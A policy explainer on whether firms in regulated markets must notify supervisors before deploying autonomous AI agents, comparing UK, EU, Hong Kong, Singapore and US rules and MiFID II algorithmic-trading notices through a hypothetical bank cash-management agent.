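# Duties to notify supervisors before deploying autonomous AI agents in regulated markets

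## What is a duty to notify, and how does it differ from a licence?

A duty to notify is a legal duty to give a public authority specified information about an activity, usually before the activity starts, but not to get the authority's permission. Governments use it when they want to know what firms plan to do but do not want to approve every case. It could apply to AI agents in regulated markets such as finance and medicine, where a firm would have to notify its supervisor before using an agent to deal with customers or patients or to handle trades.

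An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions without a person approving each one. For example, a bank might offer customers an agent that checks the balance of a current account that pays no interest, estimates upcoming bills, moves the rest of the money into savings, and brings it back before the rent is due. A chatbot that tells the customer about a better savings rate is not an agent, because the customer still has to move the money. A standing order is not an agent either, because it moves a fixed sum on a fixed date regardless of what else happens in the account.

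*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four UK regulators, defines an agent in much the same way. An agent takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions, which may include payments. A system that only looks things up does not qualify. The definition covers older kinds of algorithm as well as language models, so it depends on what the system does rather than how it was built.

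The bank here is the deployer, the firm that puts an agent to work under its own responsibility, whoever built it. It stays the deployer even if it rents the underlying model from a third-party provider, an outside company that supplies a regulated firm with a service. The supervisor is the public authority that oversees firms in a regulated market. For a British bank's dealings with its customers, that is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), whose chief executive expects agents to take on much larger roles than the cash agent's. *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) describes a coming phase of systems that "coordinate and transact", from managing household bills to trading and managing liquidity in wholesale markets.

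### From registration to licence

Rules that apply before an activity begins (ex ante rules) range from simple registration to a full licence. They differ in who must act after the firm files its documents, and in what it means if the authority does nothing.

| Rule | What the firm does | Who has to act next | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Enters itself or its system on an official list | Nobody | Nothing: the entry stands |
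| Notify and proceed | Files a notice and may start at once | The authority, if it wants to step in | Nothing: the firm is already free to act |
| Standstill | Files a notice and waits for a fixed period | The authority, before the period ends | The firm may start |
| Non-objection | Files a notice and waits for an answer | The authority, in every case | The firm may not start |
| Licence | Applies, and shows that it meets set conditions | The authority, once the firm has made its case | Usually, the firm may not start |

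Zhang and Ogus (2005), in *Licensing Procedures in Developing Countries*, distinguish registration from licensing by what officials do with the information they receive. In a registration, officials accept the information and keep it on file. In a licensing procedure, they test the applicant against conditions and have some discretion over whether to approve it. The rules between these two in the table give officials a reason to read what a firm submits, but do not make the firm prove that it should be allowed to start.

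European telecoms law offers a fairly pure example of notify and proceed. A country may ask a new operator for a short declaration giving its name, address, contact person, a description of the service and a likely start date, and the operator may begin once it has sent this. Under a similar rule, the bank could file in the morning and switch on its cash agent in the afternoon. If the supervisor had doubts, it would be investigating an agent that was already moving people's money.

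American chemicals law most clearly shows the importance of what a regulator's silence means, because Congress changed that meaning. Under the old text, in U.S. Code (2011), a manufacturer had to give notice at least 90 days before making a new chemical, and could start production if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took no action in that time. The EPA let most new chemicals through but blocked or restricted some every year, according to *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*, a summary of the law by the campaign group Toxic-Free Future.

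In 2016 Congress reversed the default. The manufacturer still gives 90 days' notice, but the current text, on govinfo, also makes the agency review the notice and reach a determination, and EPA (2016) listed this duty to make an affirmative finding on safety among the major changes. Under the old rule, a short-staffed agency meant less scrutiny. Under the new one it means a manufacturer that waits. (The new rule is a strict form of non-objection, close to a licence, since officials have to make a finding and cannot simply say that they see no problem.)

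A licence is the stricter requirement. Under the principles in the OECD's *Licensing and Permitting*, governments should require one only where they cannot regulate an activity effectively afterwards and the harm would be significant and irreversible. EU law has a similar test for services in general. Under the *Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), a country may require authorisation only if no lighter measure would work, in particular because a later inspection would come too late to be effective.

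Zhang and Ogus express the same idea as an inequality. A licence is justified when C < P × L, where C is the extra cost of checking in advance, P is the probability of a loss without the check, and L is the size of the loss that the check would prevent. They would inspect a theatre for fire risk before it opens, but not an ordinary office in a building that has already passed inspection. The inequality is harder to apply to the cash agent. One mistimed transfer costs a customer a late fee, which the bank can refund. L is much larger if the agent makes the same mistake in a million accounts on the same morning, and nobody has a good estimate of P.

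The OECD found that governments over-use licences, partly because they need to collect information. A notice can provide that information without making every firm wait for approval. In *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professors Eric Biber and J.B. Ruhl argue that light, uniform permits suit activities that each do a small and similar amount of harm, and that case-by-case review is justified where the harms are large and vary with the circumstances. Some AI agents will fit the first description and others the second, which is an argument against a single rule for all of them.

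The names of these rules are an unreliable guide to what they do. Silence usually means no under a licence, yet the EU directive makes it count as a yes once the deadline has passed, unless an overriding public interest justifies something else. (Banks cannot rely on this, because the directive leaves out financial services, as EUbusiness points out.)

One rulebook can also combine several levels of control. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investment procedures* (2011) gave American banks four routes for foreign investments: general consent, limited general consent, prior notice and specific consent. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, may suspend general consent for a particular investor under a neighbouring rule on export trading companies, set out in eCFR's *Procedures for filing and processing notices*. A supervisor can therefore apply light requirements to most firms and stricter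 ones to a firm that concerns it.

### The seven parts of a regime

Notification regimes are easier to compare when the same seven questions are asked of each. The UK's rules on taking control of a financial firm cover all seven.

1. Who files? The would-be buyer does, not the firm that it is buying.
2. What is the trigger, the fact or threshold that makes a notice due? Here it is a plan to acquire or increase control. That takes some working out: guidance from the FCA spends a chapter on who counts as a controller, including people with significant influence or indirect holdings. Some regimes add a call-in power, which lets the authority examine a case that falls below the trigger.
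3. When is the notice due? Before the purchase. The regulators then have 60 working days, and may stop the clock for up to 20 or 30 more, according to the law firm post Linklaters' *When is a change in control application complete*.
4. What does it contain? The buyer submits a standard notification, plus whatever else the regulator needs for its assessment.
5. What may the supervisor do on receiving it? It can approve, approve with conditions or object. If it has done none of these when the period ends, *Part XII Control Over Authorised Persons* of the Financial Services and Markets Act treats it as having approved.
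6. When must the firm renew it? Approval lasts a year unless the regulator sets another period, under the Act's section on *Duration of approval*. For software, which changes after launch, the likelier occasion is a material change: one large enough to require a new test, notice or registration.
7. What is the penalty for not filing? Taking control before approval is a criminal offence unless the assessment period has ended, as Radmore (2022), in *FCA updates on change in control delays*, reminded buyers. The regulator can also serve restriction notices and ask a court to order a sale of the shares, under FCA's *SUP 11.7 Acquisition or increase of control*.

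In the table's terms, this procedure is a standstill, although its statutory name is a notice. It is a demanding one because officials judge the buyer against set criteria. Its weakness, which any standstill for AI agents would share, is that the clock starts only when the regulators decide the filing is complete. According to the Linklaters post, they often call a filing incomplete when they just have further questions, and rarely use the power Parliament gave them to stop the clock in such cases. The FCA's published figures showed that every case was decided within the statutory time, but not how long buyers had waited for the clock to start. Radmore reported that in 2022 it took about six weeks just to get a case officer.

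### What a notice can do

A notice can let the supervisor stop or change a deployment, reveal patterns across firms, and make the firm examine itself. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, makes a case for all three uses, though mainly for the most advanced AI models rather than agents. Developers would have to register these models before deploying them in a country. They would tell the government, in confidence, how large the model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and what they know of its risks, but they would not have to pass any test.

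Besides disclosure, Hadfield would require business customers to check that a model is registered, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work. Suspending the registration would then quickly cut off the model's use. A notice alone doesn't give the supervisor this power to stop a model. If the bank files a notice for its cash agent, the supervisor can ask it to cap the size of transfers or to begin with a thousand customers. The bank has to agree only if the supervisor's other powers require it to, and the request may come too late if the wait between filing and launch is short. After launch, the supervisor would be asking the bank to use its kill switch, which stops a system at once and cancels its open orders or actions.

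To spot patterns across firms, a supervisor needs less advance warning but more uniform notices. Suppose thirty banks file notices for cash agents and twenty-two of them name the same model provider. No single bank can see that, and a fault in the shared model could send deposits out of all twenty-two on the same day. Rathi spoke of risks "that no one firm, regulator or sector can fully see", and of the need to map firms' dependence on model providers. Notices would help with that map if every firm answered the same questions in the same form, and they would be almost as useful a week after launch as a week before.

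A duty to notify could make a bank examine its own agent even if no official read the notice, because someone at the bank would have to find out what the agent may do with a customer's money and what happens when it misjudges a bill. Hadfield expects registration to have this effect on AI developers, who would need good internal knowledge of what they are building. This is plausible, but she argues for it without measuring it, and firms can easily reuse last year's answers. Biber and Ruhl add that burdensome paperwork can deter harmful activities that bring little benefit. A notice short enough to complete easily would lose most of that deterrent effect.

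A firm files an incident report, by contrast, after something has gone wrong. Supervisors get many of these reports, and Rathi said that 98% of the operational incidents reported to the FCA in the previous year related to technology and cyber issues. But a count of failures means little without a count of the systems that could have failed. Ten incidents would be alarming if firms were running twenty agents, but might not be if they were running twenty thousand. Incident reports also miss some kinds of harm. If the cash agent leaves slightly too much money idle in every account, customers earn less interest each month even though nothing has broken. A notice describing how the agent sets its safety margin would at least give the supervisor a place to start checking for that loss.

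### Why finance and medicine are different

In most of the economy, a duty to notify would leave it unclear whom to notify. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, warns that licensing AI would require a dedicated agency and clear standards, which would take months if not years to set up. It adds that many of its concerns about licensing also apply to registration.

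Many firms and professionals in finance and medicine already need permission to operate. The OECD gives finance and pharmaceuticals as examples of sectors that a new company needs a licence to enter. Hadfield notes that doctors and securities brokers must register before they may practise, and that the state can revoke the registration of those who break the rules. So the bank with the cash agent already answers to a supervisor that can question it and ultimately threaten its right to do business. The four UK regulators in the DRCF agree that their existing rules cover AI agents, and that a system's autonomy does not reduce the firm's responsibility for complying with the law. A duty to notify would give the supervisor more information without making the bank seek another approval, though someone would have to spend time reading the notice.

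This advantage applies only to firms the supervisor oversees. The company that built the model behind the cash agent may hold no financial licence, and a notice would tell the supervisor about that company only what the bank knows and chooses to include. A technology company that offered customers a similar agent directly, using the customers' own logins, might have no supervisor to notify.

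## Must a firm tell anyone today before it deploys an AI agent?

A firm usually does not have to tell anyone before it deploys an AI agent. Financial firms in Britain, the European Union, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States must notify their supervisors about many things, but normally because of a new product, a new supplier or a decision about someone's credit. They rarely have to do so because software will act without a person approving each step. Algorithmic trading comes closest to an exception, because firms in Britain and the EU must tell their supervisors that they do it. The bank with the cash agent may well have to talk to the FCA before launch, but only because it is offering a new kind of service. A bank that used an agent in its back office might not have to notify anyone.

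### How many firms use agents, and for what

The answer depends heavily on a survey's definition of an agent. In June 2026 The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported on a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, in which 52% of financial-sector respondents had adopted agents. That figure included the 29% of respondents who were only running pilots, so fewer than half of the adopters had gone further.

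British figures from October 2026 are higher and more detailed. They come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank of England runs with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The survey also classified agents by how much they may do alone, and firms could report more than one kind.

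| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Approximate number out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone, except that a person must approve certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

Many systems in the top row leave the action to a person, so they would not count as agents under the DRCF's definition. The cash agent would probably belong in the second row, because it moves money without asking but within limits set by the bank. A duty to notify supervisors about everything firms call an agent would have applied to about 84 of these firms, and many of the notices would have described coding assistants. A duty limited to systems with broad autonomy would have applied to two firms and would not have covered the cash agent.

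Few firms let agents do the things that would most concern a supervisor. DIGIT reported that productivity and coding agents were the most common types. Some 16% of firms used agents to send automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% had, or expected to have within a year, agents that execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story. In June, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

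The British sample is small, and the firms reported on their own practices. Firms willing to finish a long questionnaire about AI may be keener on it than other firms. I put more weight on the gap between 80% and 2% than on either number, because a modest bias in who replied could not produce a gap that large.

Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Yet only 24% of firms said they understood such third-party systems deeply, 凤凰网 reported, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety. A bank in that position could name its model provider in a notice but would struggle to explain how the model behaves when, for example, a customer's salary arrives late.

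Notices might also go out of date quickly. The research firm Gartner expected companies across all industries to scrap more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear value, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). If that is even roughly right, a supervisor that collected notices at launch but never asked when agents were switched off would soon have many abandoned projects on its list.

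### Britain's duty to be open with the regulator

Britain has a broad notification duty that could cover deploying an agent, although it wasn't written with agents in mind. Principle 11 of the FCA's rulebook requires a firm to disclose "anything relating to the firm of which the FCA would reasonably expect notice". The FCA's *SUP 15.3 General notification requirements* explains that a firm should give notice of a business expansion that could significantly affect its risks or resources, such as starting to provide a new type of product or service. The firm should do the same when it enters into, or significantly changes, a material outsourcing arrangement.

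No technology is on the list, so whether the bank must report an agent depends on what the agent is for. The cash agent looks like a new type of service, and if the bank rents the model behind it, the rental contract might also count as material outsourcing. If the bank instead uses an agent to match incoming payments to invoices, which its staff used to do, customers get the same service as before. The bank could then reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report unless the change significantly alters its risks. A trading desk that replaces its software with a more autonomous program could conclude the same, apart from any filings it must make about algorithmic trading.

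The FCA's approach is better on when a firm should give notice than on what should trigger it. The FCA expects a firm to discuss relevant matters "at an early stage", before it makes commitments inside or outside the firm. Few formal notice regimes start that early. For the cash agent, the bank would talk to its supervisor before signing with a model provider, when the supervisor's questions could still change the design.

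Firms have no standard form for describing an agent and no waiting period to observe. A firm may give notice by telephone, although the FCA wants it in writing if the matter is complex or may require the regulator to act. This is close to a notify-and-proceed system. It suits a supervisor who knows the firm well, but it would be a poor way to spot a model that many banks share, since each bank decides for itself whether to mention its provider.

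A stricter rule requires a firm to notify the FCA immediately if it learns of something that could cause serious detriment to a customer by affecting its ability to provide adequate services, or that could have serious financial consequences for other firms. This includes events that may happen in the foreseeable future, and the firm must weigh their likelihood and severity. So if tests showed that the cash agent might leave thousands of people unable to pay their rent, the bank could have to notify the FCA before any customer had used it. In practice, a bank that took the result seriously would probably fix the agent instead, and a bank that had not run the test would have no result to report.

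In June 2026, the FCA added numerical thresholds to its guidance on when firms should notify it. Firms should now report circumstances that they think may harm at least 40% of a product's customers, or may cost two or more consumers over £10,000 each. The changes concern compensation for customers, as GRIP's *FCA updates guidance on when to make a notification* explains, but the 40% test could matter a good deal for agents. A faulty agent can harm more customers than a careless employee on one desk because it applies the same mistake to everyone whose account fits the pattern, and it might reach 40% in a morning. The bank would then have to notify the FCA of the harm, even if it had not been required to give notice of the launch.

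### Reviews, speeches and expectations in 2026

British authorities spent much of 2026 deciding whether these general rules were enough for agents. *The Mills Review* gave the fullest answer in July (Mills, 2026). The FCA's board had commissioned it on the future of AI in retail finance, and it drew on 140 written submissions. It describes a spectrum of five roles for the human. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator plans and acts with it, and a consultant gets recommendations from it. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared. An observer, such as a customer with the cash agent, sets limits and watches the results while the AI acts continuously.

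Mills found that existing rules work well when people act as operators, collaborators or consultants, but come under pressure when people become approvers or observers. The main rules are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm. They come under pressure because it is harder for a bank to show that a customer understood a decision when software makes thousands of small ones, and harder for an executive to show that they took reasonable steps when a supplier keeps changing the model.

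None of the review's seven recommendations is for a duty to notify. *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, points out that Mills did not recommend any AI-specific regulation. Firms had asked for clearer interpretation of existing rules. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had similarly called for practical guidance by the end of the year on what senior managers must do to prevent harm from AI.

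Mills did, however, recommend that the FCA track how firms move along the spectrum, including where systems start to act on behalf of firms or customers. The FCA would do this through an "agentic supervisory model", in which its own AI tools would analyse data from firms in near real time and human supervisors would decide how to respond. This is the most serious alternative to a notice yet proposed in Britain. Unlike a form filed before launch, data on outcomes could show that one bank's customers earn less interest than they should.

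I doubt it removes the need for a notice altogether. Suppose the FCA's tools detect money leaving current accounts at five banks on the same morning. To find out whether agents caused it, officials would need to know which of those banks run agents and on which models. They could ask all five, but checking a list would be quicker. Mills gives a reason to expect this kind of question: savers hold £300 billion in low-interest accounts, and if enough of them let agents manage that money, it could move continuously and change how banks price savings.

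The review is also relevant to the technology company that might have no supervisor to notify. Mills recommended that the FCA examine, within three to six months, how people use general-purpose AI tools to manage their money. One possible response is the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can bring an activity under FCA rules without making every firm that does it obtain full authorisation. A brief notification would fit that regime well, though Mills did not propose one.

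Breeden had sounded more open to new rules a few days earlier. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she told central bankers on 30 June, adding that it was unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does. She said more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability "may be needed". She suggested market-wide limits that could stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash, and noted that the Treasury intended to consult on how payments regulation should adapt to agents. This was a noticeable change of tone for a central bank that had mostly promoted responsible adoption under existing rules, but she did not propose that firms give notice before deploying agents. Her disagreement with Mills is smaller than the headlines suggest, since Mills also foresaw "structural mismatch" between some rules and highly autonomous systems.

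The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out its expectations for companies that plan to launch agents. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the main concern is agents that go beyond providing information and begin to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Companies must work out whether what their agent does needs authorisation, even if they call themselves technology providers. A company that needs authorisation and lacks it must obtain a licence.

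Firms that are already authorised face a lighter demand. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks follow, and what controls they need in real time and under stress. Albu mentions no duty to send any of this to the FCA, but a bank that has met the expectation has already done most of the work of writing a notice. At the end of the month, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA had also stressed the need for clear limits on agents to protect consumers.

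The FCA learns about some agents before launch because firms volunteer for its testing schemes. It runs a sandbox for firms still experimenting and a live testing scheme for those ready to put AI in front of customers. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from both schemes and from ordinary supervision. Firms that ask the regulator to watch their tests are probably among the more careful ones, so the schemes help the FCA learn what competent deployment looks like but are unlikely to reveal much reckless deployment.

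### The Financial Stability Board's draft practices

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted on 12 non-binding "sound practices" for firms that address AI agents. According to The Standard, the draft suggests human approval for transactions above a set size and raises the possibility of treating agents as "synthetic employees" under adapted personnel rules. Freshfields' *AI in financial services* (2026) describes steps that some institutions already take: they give each agent its own identifier, stop it from dealing with outside systems unless a person approves, and put controls on transactions, especially those involving customers' money.

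These practices set out how boards should run agents, but supervisors have to find out through their normal work whether boards follow them. The FSB planned to publish the final version in October 2026. The identifiers are the part most relevant to a duty to notify. If an agent's number appears in both a notice and the bank's transaction records, a supervisor investigating a strange transfer can trace it back to what the bank said the agent was allowed to do. Without that number, officials may have no reliable way to connect the transfer to the notice.

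### The EU's two duties, and why trading escapes both

On paper, the EU has gone further than Britain. Its AI Act of 2024 contains two duties to inform the authorities before or around the launch of a "high-risk" system, and they fall on different companies.

Under Article 49, the provider of a high-risk system must register it in an EU database before putting it on the market or into service. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The entry covers matters such as the system's purpose, the data it uses and how it works in outline. A private bank that buys the system does not have to register its use, because the Act asks that only of public bodies. The database can therefore show a supervisor that a credit-scoring product exists without showing which banks rely on it. (A bank that builds its own system is also the provider, and has to register.)

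Article 27 comes closer to requiring deployers to notify a supervisor. Before first using certain high-risk systems, a deployer must assess their effect on people's fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if things go wrong. The deployer must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank's lending will normally be its financial supervisor. The Act does not require the deployer to wait after sending the results or the supervisor to approve the assessment, so this is a version of "notify and proceed" in the earlier table.

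In finance, the high-risk list covers only assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An agent that decides on its own whether to grant a personal loan would fall under both articles. The cash agent would not, as long as it only moves a customer's own money. If the bank later let the agent offer an overdraft when it misjudged a bill, and the agent judged whether the customer could repay, the bank would probably have to carry out an assessment for that feature.

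Algorithmic trading is not on the list because lawmakers drew it up around threats to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Someone refused a loan by a biased system has an obvious rights claim. A trading agent that sends thousands of bad orders can do enormous damage, but it harms people through prices and losses, and it is hard to identify anyone whose rights it affected. Securities law already applies its own controls and notice requirements to such trading. The gap is wider for agents that neither trade nor assess credit. An agent that pays invoices or moves savings can cause large losses without triggering either of the AI Act's duties.

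The duties will not take effect soon either. The high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them for these uses until 2 December 2027. Until then, supervisors will have no assessments from lenders under the AI Act to learn from, and nobody can say whether the assessments will be informative or all copied from a standard template.

### Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States

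Hong Kong has linked AI to an existing notification duty more directly than Britain has. In November 2024 its Securities and Futures Commission sent licensed firms a circular on generative AI language models. The commission treats using a model to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk, and expects a person to check the output before it reaches the client. It reminded firms planning such uses that they must notify it of significant changes in the nature of their business or the services they provide. The notice is due within seven business days after the change. The commission also encouraged firms to discuss their plans with it earlier, ideally while planning and developing the system.

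This is a sensible way to adapt an old rule, but a firm still has to notify only if its business has changed significantly. A broker that has always sent out research could argue that using a model to help write it changes nothing. The circular is also written for cases where a person stands between the model and the client. An agent that places orders directly for the client removes that person, and a notice seven days after launch would be least useful in that case.

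In November 2025, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines that explicitly cover AI agents. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of the AI they use and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. The firm would hold the inventory and show it to the supervisor on request. For a supervisor that oversees a few hundred large firms and inspects them often, this may be nearly as good as a notice, and the inventory is less likely to be out of date because the firm needs it too. It works less well for spotting a model shared by many firms, since someone would have to collect all the inventories, and firms might not have used the same categories.

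The closest requirement in American securities rules is that a broker must apply to FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, for approval before making a material change in its business operations, and must normally wait for a decision. Typical changes are making markets or underwriting securities for the first time. Giving existing work to an AI agent does not obviously count as a material change. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed rules on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology on investors, but it withdrew them in June 2025. The proposal relied on firms' own policies and records and would not have required notice before launch.

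American bank supervisors have traditionally relied on inspection. In guidance from 2011, they told banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have each model tested by people who did not build it. Examiners could read the inventory on a visit, but a bank did not have to report each new entry. Inspectors who work inside the largest banks can learn a lot this way. At a small bank that they visit once a year or less, an agent could run for months before supervisors heard of it.

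### What model developers have to report

Several governments also require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to report on them. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the Act's test for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes clear that the model will. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish information about new models when they release them. They must also give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using the models internally, and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

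From such a report, an official would learn that the model behind the cash agent is powerful, and perhaps how well it did in safety tests. The official would not learn that a bank had given the model access to a million current accounts, because the developer has no duty to report that and may not know. The same model might write birthday poems for one customer and move money for another. Most of the risk to savers comes from what the bank connected the model to, how much it may transfer and who can stop it, and only the deployer reliably knows all of that.

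Developer reports would still help a supervisor that already had notices from deployers. If a developer disclosed a dangerous fault in a model, the supervisor could look up which banks had named that model in their notices, whereas today it would have to call banks to find out.

The table sets out the main rules, including Singapore's proposal, under which nobody has to tell anyone.

| Rule | Who tells whom | What | When | Would it cover the cash agent? |
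|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Principle 11 | Firm tells the FCA | Anything the FCA would reasonably expect to know, such as a new type of service | Early, before the firm makes commitments | Probably, as a new service |
| UK: serious regulatory impact | Firm tells the FCA | Matters that could seriously harm customers or other firms | Immediately, once the firm is aware | Only if the bank sees such a danger |
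| EU: AI Act, Article 49 | Provider registers in an EU database | Purpose and outline of a high-risk system | Before sale or use, from December 2027 | No |
| EU: AI Act, Article 27 | Lender, or life or health insurer, tells the market surveillance authority | Results of a fundamental rights impact assessment | After an assessment made before first use, from December 2027 | Only if it assesses a customer's credit |
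| Hong Kong: licensing rules | Securities firm tells the Securities and Futures Commission | Significant changes in its business or services | Within seven business days after the change, with earlier discussion encouraged | Possibly, if a securities firm offered it |
| Singapore: proposed guidelines | Nobody, unless the supervisor asks | The firm's own inventory of its AI | The firm keeps it up to date | It would be in the inventory |
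| US: FINRA membership rules | Broker applies to FINRA | A material change in business operations | Before the change, with approval | No |
| EU: AI Act, powerful models | Developer tells the European Commission | That a model meets the test for high-impact capabilities | Within two weeks | No, only the model behind it |
| California: frontier AI law | Large developer tells the state | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, and serious incidents | Regularly for summaries, normally within 15 days for incidents | No, only the model behind it |

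## What do European supervisors learn when a firm notifies algorithmic trading?

Supervisors learn little from the notice itself beyond the fact that the firm trades by algorithm. The duty to notify comes from Article 17(2) of *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014), the European Union's main law on securities trading, usually called MiFID II. The firm's home supervisor may then ask for much more, and a separate regulation requires firms to keep the records they would need to answer. Firms have worked under these rules since January 2018, so Europe has several years' experience of requiring firms to notify supervisors about software that acts on its own.

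### What Article 17 requires

Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic when a computer sets at least one feature of an order with little or no human involvement. The feature might be the price, quantity, timing, or whether to place the order. Software that only passes orders on to an exchange does not count. The cash agent falls outside the definition because moving money between a current account and a savings account is not trading in securities or derivatives. If an EU bank let such an agent put spare cash into an exchange-traded fund and choose when to buy, the bank would probably have to notify supervisors.

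A firm that trades by algorithm must notify the supervisor in its home country and the supervisor of every exchange or other trading venue where it trades this way as a member. A Dutch firm that belongs to exchanges in Amsterdam, Frankfurt and Madrid would notify the Dutch, German and Spanish authorities. Banks and some venue members that don't need an investment firm licence, such as insurers, pension funds and certain commodity traders, have the same duty.

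The firm has to report only that it engages in algorithmic trading. The directive doesn't prescribe a form, set a deadline or require a waiting period after notice. Its wording covers a firm that "engages in" algorithmic trading rather than one that plans to, so a firm could argue that it may file after its first trade, which would make the duty weaker than notify and proceed.

One notice covers everything the firm does. If the Dutch firm filed in 2018 because it used a program to split large orders into small ones, Article 17 does not require a second notice when it adds fifty more programs or replaces them all with an AI agent. (Firms must separately report material changes to the conditions on which they obtained their licence, but a new trading program would probably not be one.)

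After receiving the notice, the home supervisor may require the firm, once or regularly, to describe its strategies, the parameters and limits on its systems, its main compliance and risk controls, and its tests. It may also request further information at any time. Article 17 does not give this power to the supervisor of an exchange in another country. If a Dutch firm placed unusual orders in Madrid, the Spanish supervisor would have to request the details from its Dutch counterpart, which must pass on what it has received without undue delay.

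According to *Another Step in the Right Direction?*, an article in the trade magazine WatersTechnology, an early draft would in effect have required home supervisors to ratify the parameters of firms' algorithms every year. The article questioned how Britain's regulator could do this without hiring "a small army of quants", the mathematicians who build trading models. The final text dropped annual ratification and instead lets supervisors request the parameters.

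### What firms keep in their own files

The firm keeps the details of its algorithmic trading rather than including them in the notification. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard usually called RTS 6, sets out what the firm must do and record.

Suppose the Dutch firm writes a program that buys shares after a sharp fall because the firm expects them to recover. Before launch, the firm must test the program away from live trading and check that it works properly with each exchange's systems. The tests must ensure that the program does not behave in unintended ways, that it keeps working in stressed markets, and that staff can switch it off. Someone designated by senior management must authorise the launch. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments the program trades, the price, value and number of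 its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses.

Once the program is live, pre-trade controls must block orders priced outside a set range (price collars) or above limits on value and size. They must also cap the number of messages the firm sends. A throttle disables the strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on. The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both watch the trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs a kill switch, and it must be able to identify which algorithm, trader or client was responsible for each order.

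Every year the firm must assess its systems and controls and write a validation report. The assessment includes stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Internal auditors, if the firm has any, check the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must also consider how many algorithms it runs in parallel and how far it relies on outside suppliers to develop them. This information would help a supervisor find a model that many firms share, but RTS 6 does not require the firm to submit it.

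| Information | Who holds it | When the home supervisor gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that the firm trades by algorithm | Supervisor | When the firm files its notice |
| Strategies, limits, main controls and tests | Firm | If it asks |
| Annual validation report | Firm | If it asks or inspects |
| Who changed a program, who approved the change, and when | Firm | If it asks or inspects |
| Every order and cancellation, for high-frequency traders | Firm, for five years | If it asks |
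| Serious breaches of the firm's physical or electronic security | Firm, then supervisor | Promptly, without asking |

This arrangement saves work for both supervisors and firms. Supervisors know from the notice which firms to question, and firms do not have to write to them whenever they change a program. But supervisors learn about the programs only if they ask.

### How national practice diverged

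In 2020 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, asked them how they handled the notices. Few had formal rules or had set a time for filing. A couple gave firms guidance on what to include, such as venues, types of instrument, the number of algorithms and a short description of them. Elsewhere, a firm could presumably comply with a letter of one or two sentences.

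ESMA found that few supervisors used their power to request details of firms' strategies, controls and tests. Those that did mostly asked during periodic inspections, and only a handful asked regularly at other times. Supervisors also had very little contact with one another about these firms. ESMA pointed out that some countries have many more algorithmic traders than others. A supervisor with two such firms may not need regular reports, so the small number of supervisors requesting them does not necessarily show neglect.

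The number of notices is uncertain. ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) has figures for 17 EU countries and Norway. Their supervisors had received 246 notices as the home authority and 911 as the authority for a trading venue. ESMA inferred that the average firm was active on roughly four venues, but the venue figures for individual countries add up to only 872, or about three and a half per firm. Germany accounted for about a third of both totals.

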